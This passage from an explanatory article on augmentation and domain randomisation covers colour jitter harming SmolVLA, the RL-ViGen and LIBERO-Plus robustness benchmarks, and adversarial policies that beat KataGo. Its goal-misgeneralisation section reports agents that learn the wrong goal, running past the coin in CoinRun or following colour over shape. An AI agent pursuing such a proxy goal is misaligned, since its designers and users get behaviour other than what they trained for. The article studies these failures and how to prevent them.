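A simulator can be both realistic and varied. In 2016, training with random textures worked better than training with a realistic scan, but the scan showed only one place under one set of conditions. Xue and colleagues varied the scene whether they used realistic materials or solid colours, and the realistic materials did better by about 16 points on average. Their test doors also had realistic materials, which favours that result, but real doors have such materials as well.

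Rebuilding a real place in the simulator has become easier. *AffordSim* (2026) builds a model of a scene from 10 to 20 photographs, which it can render from any viewpoint as the background behind the simulated robot. It still randomises the lighting and object textures. A reconstruction by itself prepares a robot mainly for the place in the photographs, whereas Xue and colleagues' real trials all used doors in places that the simulator had never copied.

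A generative model can instead redraw the simulator's pictures. *RoboRender* (2026) records a simulated robot at work and uses a video model to turn the recording into realistic footage, keeping the recorded actions unchanged. This loses some of what a simulator offers, because the robot never acts on the pictures it learns from. The video model might also move a drawer's handle by a centimetre, and the recorded action would then reach for the wrong place. Ordinary rendering avoids this risk because it draws every version of the drawer from the same geometry.

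## Why do trained invariances sometimes fail in new settings?

An agent can learn the invariance its designer wanted and still fail when the scene changes. The augmentation may have removed something the task needs, or the scene may change in a way the augmentation never covered. The agent may also cope with the new scene but pursue the wrong goal, or have a weakness unrelated to the invariance. All four failures are easy to miss because the agents do well in the settings they trained in. A collapse during training is much easier to notice. In *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* (2024), for example, augmentation cut one method's success at pressing a button from 77.6% to 1.3%.

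### When the augmentation removes something the task needs

Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually learn by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but their designers must also work out which changes to an image leave the correct action unchanged.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested a model of this kind, SmolVLA, under a spotlight. A search program adjusted the light's colour, brightness, height and width to lower the model's success rate as much as possible. On three sets of simulated tasks from the standard benchmark LIBERO, success rates fell from 58–89% to zero. They then trained the model on pictures with random changes of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The hue could shift by up to 180 degrees in either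 direction, so any colour could become any other. After this training, the spotlight made almost no difference.

To find out how the model had become so robust, they removed the colour from its camera images:

| LIBERO tasks | No augmentation, colour | No augmentation, grey | Augmentation, colour | Augmentation, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
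| Long | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The augmented model had learned not to rely on colour. LIBERO's tasks rarely involve objects that differ only in colour, so the benchmark scores did not reveal this problem.

The problem appeared on a real robot arm that had to pick up a red or a blue ball, as instructed, in 80 trials under normal light. SmolVLA succeeded in 78.8% of them without augmentation and 48.8% with it. Watanabe and colleagues' percentages imply that the augmented model picked up the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, which is close to chance. The model without augmentation took the wrong ball only twice. Randomising hues causes the same problem as recolouring the red and green doors in the earlier example without changing the instruction to match.

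To fix this, they left the hue unchanged and varied only the other four properties. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0% of trials in normal light, never taking the wrong ball, and in 88.8% under a coloured spotlight. When it had to tell red from pink, it succeeded in 82.5% of trials, compared with 50.0% for the model trained with random hues. The change hardly helped a second model, π0.5, which succeeded in 51.3% of trials and took the wrong ball in every failure. But π0.5 had succeeded in only 47.5% without any augmentation. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its pretraining left it unable to tell the colours apart, which would explain why preserving the hue made little difference.

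Real lamps tint a scene, so a designer may want some variation in hue. *Planckian Jitter* (2022), a paper on image recognition, proposes changing colours only in the ways that real lighting does. It notes that ordinary colour jitter suits recognising cars, which come in any colour, but makes birds and vegetables harder to recognise.

### When the new change lies outside the trained range

An agent can also rely too heavily on colour. The agent in *Learning to Manipulate Anywhere* coped with new tables, backgrounds and colourful distractors, but failed when the target object changed colour. It had learned to focus on the object, which made it less sensitive to changes in the surroundings but more sensitive to changes in the object.

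Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *RL-ViGen*, built a benchmark to measure how far such robustness extends. They trained agents with eight algorithms, including DrQ-v2, SVEA and SGQN, each in a single fixed environment, and then tested them under five kinds of change. No algorithm was best throughout:

- *Appearance and lighting.* PIE-G, whose encoder had learned from ordinary photographs, did best at finding its way around a building and at tasks with a robot hand. In simulated driving, the best method was SRM, which randomly removes coarse or fine detail from training images. Rain and darkness alter an image in a similar way.
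- *Camera view.* Random shifts gave most methods some tolerance of small camera movements. After large ones, nearly every method except SGQN failed.
- *Scene structure.* Agents that had learned to drive on highways did badly on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts, whichever algorithm had trained them.
- *Robot body.* Agents that had trained with one robot arm did badly with two others, although the commands had the same meaning for all three. Methods built for generalisation had only a slight advantage.

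When only the surroundings changed in table-top tasks, the four methods built for generalisation scored 242 to 305, while DrQ, DrQ-v2 and CURL scored 48 to 59. Yuan and colleagues point out that a new road layout or robot body changes more than the picture. It can also change what the agent's actions do, which recoloured copies of old experience don't show.

They also warn that DrQ, which seemed to generalise fairly well in the driving test, may not have done so. They suspect that it was choosing much the same actions whatever the camera showed, which would make it invariant to the weather but also to everything else in the image.

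It would help if training on one kind of variation also prepared a robot for others. Wang (2025), in *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies*, tested this on six simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and threading a needle-like part. The policies learned by imitation from demonstrations that a program had generated from a few human ones. Each policy trained with one extra kind of variation, and the table gives average success rates when something changed in the test:

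| Varied in training | Camera moved | New lighting | New table texture | New table height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 25% | 56% | 12% | 50% |
| Camera position | 77% | 28% | 8% | 17% |
| Lighting | 24% | 76% | 16% | 53% |
| Table texture | 28% | 45% | 75% | 39% |
| Table height | 16% | 63% | 18% | 73% |
| Robot arm | 30% | 52% | 20% | 56% |

The table gives little support for Wang's conclusion that the different kinds of variation reinforce one another. Each kind raised success by 20 to 63 points on its own test. Varying the camera, lighting or texture never raised success on the other visual tests by more than 4 points, which could be chance. Varying the camera position halved success under new lighting and cut it from 50% to 17% at new table heights. These policies were competent when the camera moved, so poor training in general cannot explain the drop.

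Wang used PPO to train a cube-grasping policy by trial and error in simulation. Randomising the camera, lighting, object colour and table height together raised the policy's success rate on a real robot arm from 28% to 44%, but the test does not show which of the four mattered.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on a larger scale, altering the LIBERO tasks in seven ways and trying ten vision-language-action models on them. Performance fell most when the camera moved or the robot arm started in a different pose, and usually fell less with new lighting and backgrounds. Two models from October 2026 do much better, with no extra training on the altered tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested one, ABot-M0, and *E0.5* (2026) introduced the other, which builds on networks pretrained on three-dimensional geometry.

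| Model | Camera moved | New starting pose | New lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% |
| *E0.5* | 84.4% | 83.7% | 98.5% |

The gap between changes in geometry and changes in lighting has narrowed from as much as 73 points to about 15. Unlike new lighting, a moved camera or arm changes how the robot should move in response to what it sees.

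Some of the robustness to lighting came from a well-placed camera rather than from training, so camera placement can partly substitute for augmentation. OpenVLA-OFT has a second camera on the robot's wrist, close to the object. A version without it succeeded only 68.2% of the time under new lighting and 16.8% with the main camera moved. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts.

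Pretraining can also provide some robustness. *StarVLA-α* (2026) describes a model that trained only on the standard tasks, with no augmentation aimed at robustness, yet still performed well under new lighting, backgrounds, layouts and wording. The paper attributes this to the pretrained vision-language model inside it. For changes of geometry, the most reliable approach is still to include them in training, as the 77% in Wang's camera test suggests, but each change has to be included separately.

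### When the agent pursues the wrong goal

An agent may act skilfully in a new scene but pursue the wrong goal, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this with the game CoinRun in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents with PPO on the normal game, where the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and then put the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

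Agents often touch the coin by accident on the way, which can make this failure look like partial success. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that ignored the coin. The trained agent could have scored higher just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also let the agent walk through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and these values did not clearly differ when a coin was present. The policy and the critic had thus learned different wrong goals.

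Recolouring the game would not have helped. On the training levels, an agent reaches the coin exactly when it reaches the end, so for every policy π

J_coin(π) = J_end(π)

where J_coin is the expected score if the coin earns the reward and J_end the expected score if the end of the level does. New wall colours may change how a policy behaves, but the coin is still at the end, so the two scores remain equal. A thousand levels in a hundred colour schemes give a hundred thousand variations, none of which favours one goal over the other. The agent then learns whichever is easier. Recolouring the coin as well might even make matters worse, because the coin becomes harder to recognise while the end of the level stays where it was.

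Mirroring the levels and actions would only partly help. The agent could no longer succeed by always running right, since half of the coins would be on the left, but it could still succeed by running to the far end.

Separating the two features does help. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in 55.5% of those levels, it would lose only 0.02 × 0.445, or about 0.9%, of the possible reward, yet this was enough to change the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. In mazes, however, agents trained with cheese in or near the top right corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

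When two visual features always appear together in training, an agent may learn to pursue either one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Recolouring the line during training would have broken that pairing. In contrast, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than a hundred maze agents to reach objects of various colours and shapes, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Some agents trained on one object and then on another, and they still preferred features of the first object after the second stage. Designers therefore cannot rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will prefer, and later training on the correct goal may not erase an earlier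 one.

The models in the LIBERO-Plus tests had a similar problem with instructions. Rewording the instructions did little harm, but this is weak evidence that the models understood them. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one set of tasks. When they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to pick up the original object. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on fixed links between pictures and movements than on the instruction. Training on more varied wording would not discourage this, because the correct movements stay the same however the instruction is worded. A model needs the instruction only when the same scene can call for different movements.

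Designers may not know which features are paired, so it would be useful to automatically find levels that separate them. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, do this with *regret*, the best possible score on a level minus the agent's score. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that a mouse always goes to the corner of a maze. If the cheese is there in 99.9% of levels, the mouse's average score is at least 0.999, so training that stops within 0.001 of the best average may leave it with the wrong goal. On a level with the cheese elsewhere, however, its regret can be close to 1. A program that picks training levels with high regret will keep picking those levels, however rare they were at first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent's regret is at most ε on its worst level, its average score on any mixture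 of levels is within ε of the best possible average.

In practice the method works less reliably than the theorem suggests. Ordinary domain randomisation needed about 10% of levels to separate the goals in two of the three games and about 1% in the third. In the corner game, every regret-based method tested succeeded with 1%. But in a game where agents had to use keys to open chests, the most flexible of these methods did worse than domain randomisation. It estimated the best possible score from the best result so far, and agents seldom did well by chance in the levels that separated the goals. Given the true best scores, the same method worked in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

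All of this assumes that such levels exist or that the program can create them, and that the reward is correct in them. In an alternative from the 2023 CoinRun paper, the agent keeps learning from levels with moved coins without being told its rewards there, but the designer still needs those levels.

### When robustness to one change leaves another weakness

KataGo trains on randomly rotated and reflected positions, and the eight orientations are exact symmetries of Go, but it still has a serious weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat it. The program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It wins mainly by leading KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring while KataGo still evaluates it as safe. Human experts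 can learn this strategy and win without a computer's help, and it also works against other strong Go programs.

Symmetry does not prevent this, since a network can misjudge a ring the same way in all eight orientations. Rotated copies could teach KataGo about rings only if its training games contained enough rings. Wang and colleagues did not compare versions of KataGo with and without rotated data, so their result does not show whether the copies affected the weakness.

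KataGo's developers responded by adding the missing positions. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from handwritten examples of the attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new attackers against the improved network. One won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, using a new trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. Another, which used a new kind of ring, won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move and 27% when it searched 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024). More search therefore helps, but it takes much more computation.

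The researchers tried two further defences. In the first, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. The defender learned to withstand the original attack, but a new variant, trained with about a twentieth of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of games. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design was causing the weakness. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the resulting program was also vulnerable to the original attack. KataGo's own switch to transformers in August 2026 is therefore unlikely to fix the problem by itself. It is encouraging that training can defend against any one fixed attack, but attackers who are free to look for a new one have so far found one.

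### Questions to ask before choosing an augmentation

- What does the agent need to get from the picture? Take away colour, or anything else that matters, and test the trained agent again. If its score does not fall on a task that depends on what is missing, the augmentation has gone too far.
- Does anything else have to change with the picture, such as the action, the reward or the instruction? On a robot, even a symmetry that looks right on paper can do harm if the camera angle or the hardware breaks it.
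- What will be different after training, and will it alter the correct movement or only the picture? New colours are no preparation for a higher table.
- Which features always occur together with the reward? Find or build some levels that separate them, use a few in training and keep others for testing.
- Does the agent still learn the original task well? Strong changes can unsettle the learning targets, overly wide ranges can slow training, and a change that suits one game may ruin another.
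- Would a wrist camera, a pretrained encoder or more varied levels achieve the same thing with less risk?
- Has anyone searched for failures outside the planned list of changes? An average over random tests can miss a weakness that a determined opponent will find.
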